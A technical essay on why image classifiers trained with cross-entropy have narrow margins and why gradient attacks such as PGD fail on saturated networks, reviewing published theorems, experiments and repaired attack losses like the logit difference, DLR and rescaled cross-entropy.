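Take two training points, (21, 1) from one class and (19, 1) from the other. The best boundary is the vertical line $x_1=20$, which has an input margin of 1 in Euclidean distance. A linear classifier computes the score $w_1x_1+w_2x_2+b$ and predicts the first class when the score is positive. Soudry and colleagues' theorem has no separate bias, but it covers this classifier if every point gets a third coordinate equal to 1, which the bias multiplies. Gradient descent on cross-entropy then converges in direction to the shortest vector $(w_1,w_2,b)$ with

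$$21w_1+w_2+b\ge 1,\qquad 19w_1+w_2+b\le -1$$

Subtracting the second condition from the first gives $w_1\ge1$. At $w_1=1$ the other two components must add to −20, and a larger $w_1$ would need a more negative sum. The shortest vector splits the −20 equally, so training tends towards the direction (1, −10, −10). The distance from either point to the boundary is then $1/\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}=1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, a tenth of the largest possible distance.

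The boundary still passes through (20, 1), midway between the points, but it runs almost parallel to the line that joins them. Moving the first point from (21, 1) to (20.99, 1.10) brings it to the boundary. Nearly all of that change is in the second coordinate, which is the same for both training points and so carries no information about the class. Because $w_2$ and $b$ both multiply a 1, they receive identical gradients at every step and stay equal if they start equal.

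The theorem of Nar and colleagues generalises this example. Suppose that the classes are linearly separable and that all training points lie in an affine subspace, meaning a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent that need not pass through the origin. There are then perpendicular unit vectors $r_k$ along which every point has the same coordinate $\Delta_k$. Let $\gamma$ be the best possible margin, and scale the learned weights $w$ and bias $B$ so that the scores of points from opposite classes differ by at least 2, with equality for some pair. The margin that cross-entropy reaches is at most

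$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{\gamma^2}+B^2\sum_k\Delta_k^2}}$$

The proof uses the form of the limiting solution, in which the weight vector $w$ is a weighted sum of points from one class minus a weighted sum of points from the other, and $B$ is the same combination with every point replaced by 1. The component of $w$ along $r_k$ is therefore $B\Delta_k$. This component does not help separate the classes, but it makes $w$ longer, which reduces the margin. In the example, $\gamma=1$, $\Delta=1$ and $B=-10$, which gives $1/\sqrt{101}$ again.

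Nar and colleagues infer that the margin will probably shrink as the dimension of the data falls, because more terms $\Delta_k^2$ enter the sum. But training also determines $B$, and its value depends on that sum. For example, if the second coordinate of both points is $c$ instead of 1, the solution has $w_2=-20c/(1+c^2)$ and $B=-20/(1+c^2)$.

| Shared second coordinate $c$ | Learned bias $B$ | Margin |
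|---|---|---|
| 0 | −20 | 1 |
| 1 | −10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | −0.20 | 0.45 |
| 100 | −0.002 | 0.98 |

A large offset does less harm than a moderate one, because a small weight on a large constant coordinate can replace the bias. Several constant coordinates act like a single one of size $\sqrt{\sum_k\Delta_k^2}$, so low dimension alone doesn't determine the harm.

Squared error on the raw score, with targets of 1 and −1, leads to the same boundary, so the tilt does not require cross-entropy. Starting from zero, gradient descent on squared error finds the shortest weight vector that fits the targets exactly, which is again (1, −10, −10). The boundary tilts because training treats the bias as one more weight and favours short weight vectors. If the constant third coordinate is 20 instead of 1, the same bias needs a smaller weight, and the margin rises to 0.999 under either loss.

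Centring the data also fixes the problem in the example. Subtracting the mean, (20, 1), turns the points into (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The second coordinate is zero, so $w_2$ receives no gradient, and the two points' gradients for the bias cancel. The boundary becomes vertical, with a margin of 1. In general, centring makes the subspace pass through the origin, which sets every $\Delta_k$ to zero and removes the extra term from the bound. This eliminates the tilt, but the bias may still be somewhat off if the best boundary does not pass through the mean of the data.

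### From two points to a deep network

In a deep network, the theorem applies to the features that enter the last layer. Nar and colleagues argue that these features usually have low rank, meaning they span few dimensions. They prove an extreme case, in which features from a linear layer whose weights start at zero all end up on one line through the origin. They also trained a four-layer convolutional network on two CIFAR-10 classes. Its 84-dimensional features had rank 2 after gradient descent with momentum. With Adam or batch normalisation, about 20 dimensions contained almost all the variance.

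For the theorem's bound to be below the best margin $\gamma$, the features must lie away from the origin, as the two points in the example do, as well as have low rank. On a line through the origin, every perpendicular coordinate $\Delta_k$ is zero and the bound equals $\gamma$. Features away from the origin are plausible when they come from ReLU units, whose outputs are never negative and so usually have a positive mean. Subtracting the mean from the input pixels, a common preparation step, does not centre these later features.

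A more serious gap lies between the features and the input. The theorem limits the distance to the boundary in feature space, whereas an attacker changes pixels. If the earlier layers magnify small changes, even a wide margin in feature space is narrow in the input. Nar and colleagues ran into this problem themselves. They first proposed training on differences between points $x_i$ of one class and $y_j$ of the other:

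$$\sum_{i,j}\log\big(1+e^{-w^\top(x_i-y_j)}\big)$$

Any offset that all points share cancels when one point is subtracted from another. They proved that gradient descent on this loss finds the maximum-margin direction of a linear classifier. The bias can then be set so that the boundary lies midway between the classes. For the two points above, the difference is (2, 0), so the boundary is vertical. But when they applied the loss to the features of a neural network, it did not produce a large margin in the input space.

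The version that worked, which they call differential training, replaces the logistic function by a square:

$$\sum_{i,j}\big(w^\top\phi(x_i)-w^\top\phi(y_j)-1\big)^2$$

where $\phi$ stands for all layers but the last. They tested it on the aeroplanes and horses of CIFAR-10, again with a four-layer convolutional network. Both losses gave zero training error, and test accuracy was 93.65% with cross-entropy and 94.65% with differential training. PGD fooled the cross-entropy network with small changes. It failed on most images, in both the training and the test set, when the network had learned by differential training. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest successful change, gave a similar ranking.

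The contrast between these two losses weakens the paper's explanation. Both remove the shared offset and so fix the flaw the theorem describes, but only squared error helped in the input space. Nar and colleagues suggest that squared error makes the earlier layers less sensitive to small changes. If so, the gain comes from $\phi$, not from a better boundary in the last layer. The test also used only two classes, a small network and gradient-based attacks that predate AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy may be too high. Nar and colleagues concede that poor margins are "in fact not peculiar to the cross-entropy loss" and expect other well-known losses to fail as well.

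### Whether saturation stops the boundary from moving

Another argument against cross-entropy is that its gradient shrinks once a network fits the training examples, so the decision boundary might stay where it first separated the classes. If the boundary is close to the data at that point, this saturation would leave the network vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations.

In the linear case, as Soudry and colleagues showed, the boundary keeps moving, though ever more slowly. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of this result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters $\theta$ by $c$ multiplies its outputs by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. A ReLU network without biases has this property, with $L$ equal to its number of layers. To discount mere growth of the logits, Lyu and Li divided the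 margin by the scale of the parameters:

$$\bar\gamma(\theta)=\frac{\text{smallest logit margin on the training set}}{\lVert\theta\rVert^L}$$

They proved that once the training loss is low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases, and that it approaches $\bar\gamma$ as training continues. The direction of the parameters approaches a stationary point of the problem

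$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\lVert\theta\rVert^2\quad\text{such that every training example has a logit margin of at least 1}$$

A stationary point satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, but it may not be the best solution. The proof for ReLU networks covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The normalised margin gives a lower bound on the input margin. If the output of the rescaled network changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of input distance, then closing a logit gap of $\bar\gamma$ requires moving the input by at least $\bar\gamma/\beta$. A rising normalised margin therefore raises this lower bound on the training set, provided $\beta$ does not rise too.

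To test this, Lyu and Li kept training a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST long after it reached perfect accuracy. With a constant step size, the normalised margin (here the margin divided by the product of the layers' norms) grew to only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ in 10,000 epochs. They then made the step size inversely proportional to the loss, which compensates for the shrinking gradient, and rewrote the loss calculation to avoid underflow.

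| Epochs | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.95 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 11.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.1% |

When Lyu and Li attacked the networks with the Carlini–Wagner method under the Euclidean norm, the one from the end of training was clearly more robust than the one from epoch 38, on both training and test images. But robustness grew much less than the normalised margin, which grew 21-fold. From epoch 935 to 10,000, robustness improved marginally or not at all for some budgets, and the five networks were almost equally robust to changes below about 0.2 in test images. Lyu and Li suggest that the sensitivity $\beta$ also changed during training.

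A loss of 10⁻⁸⁸² implies a logit margin above 2,000 on every training image. With margins that large, the cross-entropy gradient would have been zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so a PGD attack on cross-entropy would have failed and the network would have seemed almost perfectly robust. Lyu and Li used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which works on the logits directly, so the improvement they measured is more credible. It persisted when they varied the attack's settings.

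How slow the boundary's movement can be is the subject of a paper from March 2026. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a network of two ReLU units with a single number $x$ as input:

$$\Phi(x)=\max(0,\,w_1x+b_1)-\max(0,\,w_2x+b_2)$$

The training points are −1 and 1, with labels to match, so the best boundary is at 0 and has a margin of 1. They used the exponential loss, which behaves like cross-entropy at large margins. Each unit eventually responds to only one of the two points, and the boundary then lies at

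$$x^\star=\frac{b_2-b_1}{w_1-w_2}$$

The numerator converges to a constant that depends on the initial parameters, while the denominator grows like $\log t$. Gradient descent therefore reaches the best boundary in the limit, but the distance to it shrinks only like $1/\log t$ for almost every initialization that already classifies both points well enough.

Suppose the biases start at zero, with $w_1=2.8$ and $w_2=-0.4$. The boundary is initially at 0, but the unit with the smaller weight has the larger loss, so it changes faster and moves the boundary away from 0. For small steps, the path is as follows.

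| Step size × number of steps | Boundary | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 10⁶ | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 10¹² | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Smorodinsky and colleagues call convergence to the best margin prohibitively slow. In 2,368 of 10,000 trials from random weights, the model learned to classify both points. They calculate that in about a tenth of such runs, the numerator of the fraction that gives the gap from the best margin settles at 1 or more. Getting within 0.01 of the best margin then takes a denominator of about 100, which requires a number of steps exponential in 100.

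Yet slow convergence to the optimum does not necessarily leave the boundary close to the data. In the run above, the margin is always at least 0.8 of the best possible value. The shortfall would have to be much larger to explain why an image classifier errs after a change of 8/255 per pixel. Shrinking gradients do leave boundaries short of their limit, but neither this theorem nor the MNIST experiment shows that the shortfall is large enough to account for adversarial examples.

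### When the limit itself is fragile

The decision boundary that training converges to may lie close to the data. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that this happens for two-layer ReLU networks under certain conditions, even though robust networks exist that fit the same data.

Their simplest example has $d$ training points in $d$ dimensions. Point $i$ is $\sqrt d$ in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere, and half of the points belong to each class. One robust network has a ReLU unit for each point, with weights $2x_i/d$ and a bias of −1. Each point activates only its own unit, and the negative bias keeps the other units inactive until the input moves by $\sqrt d/2$, so no smaller change can alter the prediction.

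Another network halves the weights to $x_i/d$ and sets the biases to zero. It gives the same outputs on the training points, 1 or −1, with smaller parameters, so it is better by the criterion that gradient descent favours. But each point is exactly at the threshold of every other unit. A small step towards all points of the opposite class activates $d/2$ units at once, and their contributions add up, so a change of length $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$ turns an output of 1 into −1 in any dimension. With 10,000 dimensions, the robust network withstands any change shorter than 50.

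As in the two-point example, a preference for small parameters discourages the use of biases, which makes the boundary less robust. Again, this effect is not specific to cross-entropy. Both networks output exactly 1 or −1 on the training points, so both fit squared error perfectly, and a small weight penalty would favour the fragile network under that loss too.

The general theorem assumes $m$ nearly perpendicular points of length $\sqrt d$, with $m$ at most about $\frac{d}{3(1+p)}$, where $p$ is the largest inner product between any two of them. If each class makes up a fixed share of the data, then at every stationary point of the margin problem, a single vector of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ changes the prediction for every training point when it is added to the points in one class and subtracted from those in the other. The result holds for any network width and any starting point from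 which gradient flow fits the data.

Vardi and colleagues also tested random points in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ up to 1,000 and as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples, far more than the theorem allows. At least 92% of the examples had logit margins within 10% of the smallest, and a single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ caused the network to misclassify all of these. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference.

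The theorem covers only training points, and random points have no pattern that a classifier could generalise. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, removed both limitations. Their data come from $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, whose centres have length $\sqrt d$ and are nearly perpendicular. The number of clusters can't be too large relative to the correlations between them. If there are enough examples to cover every cluster and gradient flow reaches a small loss, it converges to a network that classifies almost all new points correctly. Changes of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ are enough to make this network misclassify almost all of them, although there is a two-layer network that withstands changes of length $\sqrt d/8$.

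The reason is that the trained network responds to the directions of all $k$ clusters at once, much as a linear classifier would. Small steps against the direction of each cluster in the correct class and towards each cluster in the other class add up to a large change in the score. Frei and colleagues note that when the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example would be both accurate and robust, so the vulnerability does not come from the data. The gap depends on having many clusters, because with $k$ fixed, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is of the same order as $\sqrt d$ and the theorem does not show that the network is vulnerable.

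### The same loss with a different activation

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept this type of data and changed the network. Their $K$ clusters, which they call subclasses, have perpendicular centres of length 1 and little spread, and the labels reveal only which of two classes a cluster belongs to. Instead of the ReLU output $\max(0,w^\top x)$, each unit computes

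$$\frac{\max(0,\,w^\top x)^p}{\lVert w\rVert^{p-1}}$$

For an input of length 1, this is the ReLU output multiplied by the $(p-1)$th power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With $p=1$ it is the ordinary ReLU. A larger $p$ suppresses inputs that point in a different direction from the unit's weights.

The difference arises early in training. When the initial weights are tiny, the units rotate before they grow. With $p=1$, all the clusters in a unit's class that activate it pull on it equally, so it turns towards the class average. With $p=3$, the squared cosine weights each cluster's pull, so the nearest cluster dominates and the unit turns towards that cluster's centre. Both resulting classifiers are accurate on unaltered data, but their input margins differ. A change of about $1/\sqrt K$ (0.32 with ten clusters) is enough to make a network of class averages err,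 while a network of cluster centres withstands changes up to about $\sqrt2/2$ (0.71), which is half the distance between two centres and the best that any classifier can do.

Min and Vidal proved these margins for idealised classifiers and conjectured that training finds them. Training did find them in their experiments, which used ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions and networks with 2,000 units. *Feature Averaging* (2024) later proved the conjecture for ReLU networks in a slightly different setting, with the second layer fixed. According to Smorodinsky and colleagues, Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that gradient flow learns the robust solution with the new activation.

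Networks with both activations were trained on the same loss, exponential or logistic. In this setting, a saturating loss can lead to either the widest possible margin or a poor one, depending on the combination of architecture, data and initial weights. Min and Vidal also trained networks with cross-entropy to tell even from odd MNIST digits, where each digit is a natural subclass. Robust accuracy under an improved version of PGD rose with $p$, but the theory doesn't explain this gain because the units did not learn individual digits and the initial weights were not small.

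All of these theorems describe two-layer networks, and most assume perturbations measured in Euclidean distance and clusters or data points that are nearly orthogonal. Photographs are not nearly orthogonal in pixel space, where images of different classes are often strongly correlated. The theorems show that gradient training can produce a fragile network even when a robust one exists, but not how much of a deep image classifier's fragility arises this way.

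### Explanations that do not depend on the loss

One rival explanation is that vulnerability grows with the number of pixels. An attack with a small budget $\epsilon$ under the maximum norm can change a logit difference by about $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its derivatives with respect to the inputs. With the usual scale of initial weights, each of the $d$ derivatives is about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, so their sum is about $\sqrt d$. This sum is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, so the same budget can change the logit difference about seven times as much for the larger image. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, proved this growth for many architectures at the start of training. In their experiments, it persisted after both ordinary and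 adversarial training, though stronger regularisation weakened it.

Fragility grows with the number of pixels because of how networks are initialized and because training does little to change this. The growth is not inevitable, since a score that averages all $d$ pixels has derivatives of $1/d$, which add up to 1 at any resolution. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analysed the gradient of the loss, which saturation shrinks without moving any boundary. In a confident network, only the gradients of the logit differences, compared with the logit margin, indicate the distance to the boundary.

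Leftover initial weights can also make a network fragile on their own. Whatever the loss, the gradient on a first-layer weight vector is a linear combination of training inputs. If those inputs all lie in a linear subspace, training never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to it, and an attacker can exploit the random initial values that remain. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved in 2023 that two-layer ReLU networks trained on such data have small adversarial perturbations perpendicular to the subspace, and that smaller initial weights or a weight penalty reduce the problem.

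In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued that adversarial vulnerability comes from the data, because images contain patterns that predict the class well but that a small change can reverse. To test this, they slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a second network trained only on these images still learned to classify ordinary test images. It got 63% right when the wrong classes were random and 44% when each class was always changed to the same other class, compared with 10% for guessing.

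The small changes must therefore have contained information about real images. If so, a boundary close to the data results partly from using every predictive pattern, and any loss that rewards accuracy would encourage it. But the experiment doesn't show that all adversarial changes contain such information. Changes that exploit the tilted boundary in the two-point example carry no information about the class, because the second coordinate is the same for both points.

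In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested whether adversarial vulnerability is related to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Small changes to many features can then add up to a large change in another. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 1 to the target. In toy models, Gorton and Lewis found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, they showed only that adversarial training affects superposition, so it remains open whether less superposition would make such a network robust.

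*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility in neural network classifiers* (2024) offers a related explanation. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in each of $d$ coordinates. Their distance is $\sqrt d$, so the best boundary has a margin of $\sqrt d/2$. A classifier that uses only one coordinate is just as accurate, but its margin is 1/2, smaller by a factor of $\sqrt d$. The paper derives the same factor for neural networks in simplified settings. Min and Vidal's class averages also compress many features into a few, so compression may be an outcome of gradient training rather than a separate cause.

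### Experiments that could separate the causes

These explanations overlap, but they predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing and keeps the loss, the data and the rest of the network the same.

| Proposed cause | Change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt from the bias | Centre the last layer's features | Input margins widen |
| Boundary stopped too early | Raise the step size as the loss falls | Margins on test images keep widening |
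| Averaging of subclasses | Change the activation function | Units separate the subclasses and margins widen |
| Number of pixels | Enlarge the images without adding detail | Margins per pixel shrink like $1/\sqrt d$ |
| Leftover initial weights | Start with smaller weights | Changes outside the data's subspace must be larger |
| Superposition | Widen a layer or force its features apart | Overlap falls and margins widen |

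Lyu and Li's training schedule and Min and Vidal's activation are early versions of two of these experiments, and both gave encouraging but limited results on MNIST. Testing whether fragile features depend on the loss requires a different experiment. If a cross-entropy network can learn the classes from small changes designed to fool a network trained with squared error, then those features do not depend on the loss.

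The most direct test of cross-entropy is to train two copies of a network from the same initial weights, one with cross-entropy and one with squared error on the raw logits, until they are equally accurate on unaltered images. If cross-entropy makes networks truly fragile, the copy trained with it should have consistently smaller input margins across architectures and datasets. The comparison has to use attacks that saturation cannot stall, or the cross-entropy network may look more robust than it is. On small networks, verification software can compute the input margin exactly, so the result doesn't depend on how well an attack works.

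## Why gradient attacks fail on saturated classifiers, and how they are repaired

PGD with cross-entropy can fail on a saturated network because of the weight that the softmax gives to each part of the attacker's gradient.

### How the softmax weights the input gradient

The input gradient of the cross-entropy weights each logit's gradient by that class's probability minus its label. The probabilities sum to one, so the correct class's factor, $p_y-1$, equals minus the sum of all the other probabilities. Substituting this gives

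$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}=\sum_j (p_j-\delta_{yj})\,\nabla_x z_j=\sum_{i\neq y}p_i\,\nabla_x(z_i-z_y)$$

Each term on the right is the direction in which the logit of wrong class $i$ rises fastest relative to the correct class's logit, weighted by the probability of class $i$. For the cat image in the 2 × 2 classifier, the dog direction is (−2, 3, −2, 1) with a weight of 0.117, and the frog direction is (−4, 2, −3, 1) with a weight of 0.016. The gradient's direction depends on the ratio of the weights, and its size scales with their total, $1-p_y$.

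Under the maximum norm, PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a gradient as small as 10⁻³⁰ doesn't weaken the attack unless rounding changes the signs. In 32-bit arithmetic, the factor multiplying the correct class's logit gradient rounds to zero above a logit margin of about 17, and the factors for the other classes do too above about 103 (87 on some hardware).

Multiplying the example's logits by 10 gives a margin of 20, which is in the first stage. The computed gradient has lost the cat term, so it points towards a higher dog logit regardless of the effect on the cat logit. Its signs are (+, +, −, +), while the exact gradient's are (−, +, −, +). One step with a budget of 0.3 produces the image (1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.7), with the first pixel capped at 1. The logits are then 27 for cat and 21 for dog, so the attack fails, although the exact gradient would have succeeded. PGD recovers on its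 next step, because the margin is now 6 and rounding no longer matters.

At a factor of 100, every entry of the gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the image unchanged at every step, just as the fast gradient sign method does. A random starting point helps only if the margin at that point is below the threshold.

Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, measured how zeros in the perturbation affect an attack. They ran PGD in 16-bit arithmetic on a CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. At every step they rescaled the logits so that the gap between the two largest had a fixed value. Measured robust accuracy rose with the number of zeros in the perturbation. Once the gap passed the underflow threshold, the perturbation was zero everywhere, and robust accuracy equalled accuracy on unaltered images.

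### A failure after ordinary training

In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Kaleel Mahmood and colleagues found the same failure in undefended networks that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They trained the networks on 42,679 greyscale scans of 40 × 50 pixels, each clearly blank or clearly filled, and the networks classified almost every validation image correctly.

The team then ran 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.031 on 500 marks and 500 non-marks that each model had classified correctly. They counted the images whose input gradient was exactly zero at the first step. The last column shows the average probability of the wrong class over the attack.

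| Model | Images | Zero gradient at first step | Mean probability of wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier (SVM) | marks | 0 of 500 | 0.006 |
| Linear classifier (SVM) | non-marks | 0 of 500 | 0.127 |
| Small convolutional network | marks | 500 of 500 | 0 |
| Small convolutional network | non-marks | 0 of 500 | 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| ResNet-20 | marks | 500 of 500 | 0 |
| ResNet-20 | non-marks | 500 of 500 | 0 |

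The small network shows that a correct-class probability that rounds to 1 does not stop the attack completely unless the wrong class's probability also underflows to 0. The network gave the correct class an average probability of 1 on both marks and non-marks. On non-marks, the wrong class kept a probability of about 10⁻²¹, which corresponds to a margin of about 48, and no image lost its gradient. On marks, the wrong class's probability was exactly 0, and all 500 images lost theirs.

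One image that the ResNet-20 classified as a mark had logits of 18.5 and −18.1. The wrong class had a probability of 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the attacker still had a usable gradient. Another image classified as a mark had logits of 49.2 and −48.6, and its gradient was zero. Its margin of 97.8 is slightly below the 32-bit limit of 103, so that format could still have stored the wrong class's probability, about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The zero gradient suggests that the software or the processor set the very smallest numbers to zero.

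Adding 423,703 harder images to the training data, all artificial and close to the line between marked and blank, reduced the problem in one network. The ResNet-20 then had zero gradients on only 23 marks and 156 non-marks, but the small network still had them on 498 marks.

*Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) described a "zero loss" effect in small CIFAR-10 networks, trained with and without weight decay. This predates the work of Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to see the effect in undefended classifiers.

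### The logit-difference loss

The simplest repair removes the softmax from the attack. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner did this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), after earlier attacks had failed against defensive distillation, a defence that enlarges the logits. Their loss is, in its untargeted form, minus the logit margin:

$$L_{\mathrm{CW}}=\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y$$

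The logit margin $\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y$ is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the input. Its gradient is $\nabla_x(z_i-z_y)$ for the strongest wrong class $i$. This is one term of the cross-entropy gradient without its probability factor. Carlini and Wagner also used a constant $\kappa$ to set how far the wrong class must lead before the attack stops. They compared seven objectives, and *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* confirms that the choice matters. With an objective computed from the logits, Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled two small CIFAR-10 networks on every image, whereas objectives computed from the softmax output or the cross-entropy could suffer from the zero-loss problem.

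On the ballot images, the repair completely changed the results for some networks. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 clear marks and non-marks under Auto-PGD, AutoAttack's improved version of PGD.

| Network and training images | Attack loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 32/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, clear images | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20, clear images | logit difference | 100% | 100% | 92.1% | 0% |
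| ResNet-20, borderline images added | cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20, borderline images added | logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small network, clear images | cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Small network, clear images | logit difference | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With a budget of 255/255, the attacker can replace the image with any other, so true robustness is zero. The small network's 50% under cross-entropy is what one would expect if the attack succeeded on every non-mark and failed on every mark.

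The ResNet-20 trained on both clear and borderline images had no robustness at even the smallest perturbation budget, though the attack using cross-entropy revealed only part of this weakness. The ResNet-20 trained only on clear images had zero gradients on all 1,000 test images, yet the repaired attack found no adversarial example at a budget of 8/255. Zero gradients therefore do not imply that a network is fragile.

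### Two losses that ignore the scale of the logits

The logit-difference loss grows and shrinks with the logits. That makes no difference to a sign step at ordinary scales, but Croce and Hein pointed out that an extreme rescaling could mask its gradient too. Their difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) divides the loss by another logit difference:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}=\frac{L_{\mathrm{CW}}}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

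Here $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by the same factor scales the numerator and denominator equally, and adding a constant to all logits changes neither. For a correctly classified input, the loss lies between −1 and 0. The loss needs at least three classes, so for the two-class ballots Mahmood and colleagues kept only the numerator, which is the logit-difference loss.

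Yu and Xu kept the cross-entropy and rescaled the logits inside it. Let $\Delta=z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_2}$ be the gap between the two largest logits. Their loss, which they call MIFPE, is

$$L_{\mathrm{MIFPE}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(T z/\Delta,\;y\big)$$

with $T$ close to 1. The attack recomputes $\Delta$ at every step but treats it as a constant when it differentiates. The softmax therefore always sees a gap of $T$ between its two largest inputs, however confident the network is, and every class still contributes to the gradient.

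The table compares the losses on the 2 × 2 classifier with its logits multiplied by 100. The last column gives the logits after one sign step with a budget of 0.3.

| Attack loss | Input gradient, original logits | Input gradient, logits × 100, 32-bit | Logits of cat and dog after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (−0.30, 0.38, −0.28, 0.13) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 300 and 100 |
| Logit difference | (−2, 3, −2, 1) | (−200, 300, −200, 100) | 120 and 160 |
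| DLR | (0, 0.5, −0.125, 0.125) | (0, 0.5, −0.125, 0.125) | 210 and 190 |
| Rescaled cross-entropy, $T=1$ | (−0.42, 0.46, −0.38, 0.17) | (−0.42, 0.46, −0.38, 0.17) | 120 and 160 |

Attacks using the logit difference or the rescaled cross-entropy fool the network in one step. The DLR attack doesn't, because the first entry of its gradient is zero in exact arithmetic. Darkening the first pixel narrows cat's leads over dog and frog in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same. A second step corrects this, because cat's lead over dog is then so small that the denominator hardly affects the gradient, and all four of its signs are right.

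Yu's 2025 paper asks which value of $T$ is best. For an attack that has not yet succeeded, the main term of the gradient is proportional to

$$g(T)=\frac{T}{\Delta}\,\big(1-p_{\pi_1}\big)$$

where $p_{\pi_1}$ is the largest probability after rescaling. A large $T$ makes the second factor vanish, which is saturation, and a small $T$ makes the first factor small. Rounding errors have a roughly fixed maximum size, so they do least damage where $g$ is largest. With two classes this is at $T\approx1.28$, and for the cat image it is at about 1.15. Yu's version of the loss, T-MIFPE, recomputes the best value before every step and uses a different rule once the network misclassifies the image.

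### How much cross-entropy overstates robustness

Yu ran 100 steps of PGD with each of these losses on published networks and compared the results with AutoAttack's. All the networks below were trained on CIFAR-10 to resist attacks, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Logit difference | DLR | Rescaled, $T=1$ | Rescaled, best $T$ | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
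| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.15% | 40.12% | 39.77% |
| Wide ResNet-70-16, extra data | 67.96% | 66.70% | 66.78% | 65.96% | 65.95% | 65.87% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.27% | 53.27% | 53.08% |
| MMA | 47.69% | 48.66% | 48.69% | 47.24% | 47.05% | 39.76% |
| YOPO | 46.05% | 47.02% | 47.55% | 45.08% | 45.08% | 44.83% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.57% | 43.21% |

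Of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks tested with this budget, 13 had a cross-entropy result 1.2 to 3.4 percentage points above AutoAttack's. The extreme exception is the Atzmon network, where the difference was 39 points. Yu and Xu had measured the gap between this network's two largest logits at about 5,000 to 25,000, far beyond the underflow threshold. Removing the softmax or rescaling the logits eliminates nearly all of the overstatement, so saturation accounts for it.

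Rescaling the loss also strengthens single-step attacks. In another comparison by Yu and Xu, the fast gradient sign method left 79.83% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 49.76% with the rescaled loss. (The caption attributes these figures to TRADES, but the other numbers beside them match the Atzmon network.) More elaborate losses don't necessarily help. In 2020 Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues proposed GAMA, an attack that adds a term to the usual loss to find better gradient directions. It was stronger than cross-entropy on most of the 15 networks, but on the Atzmon network it left accuracy at 79.69%.

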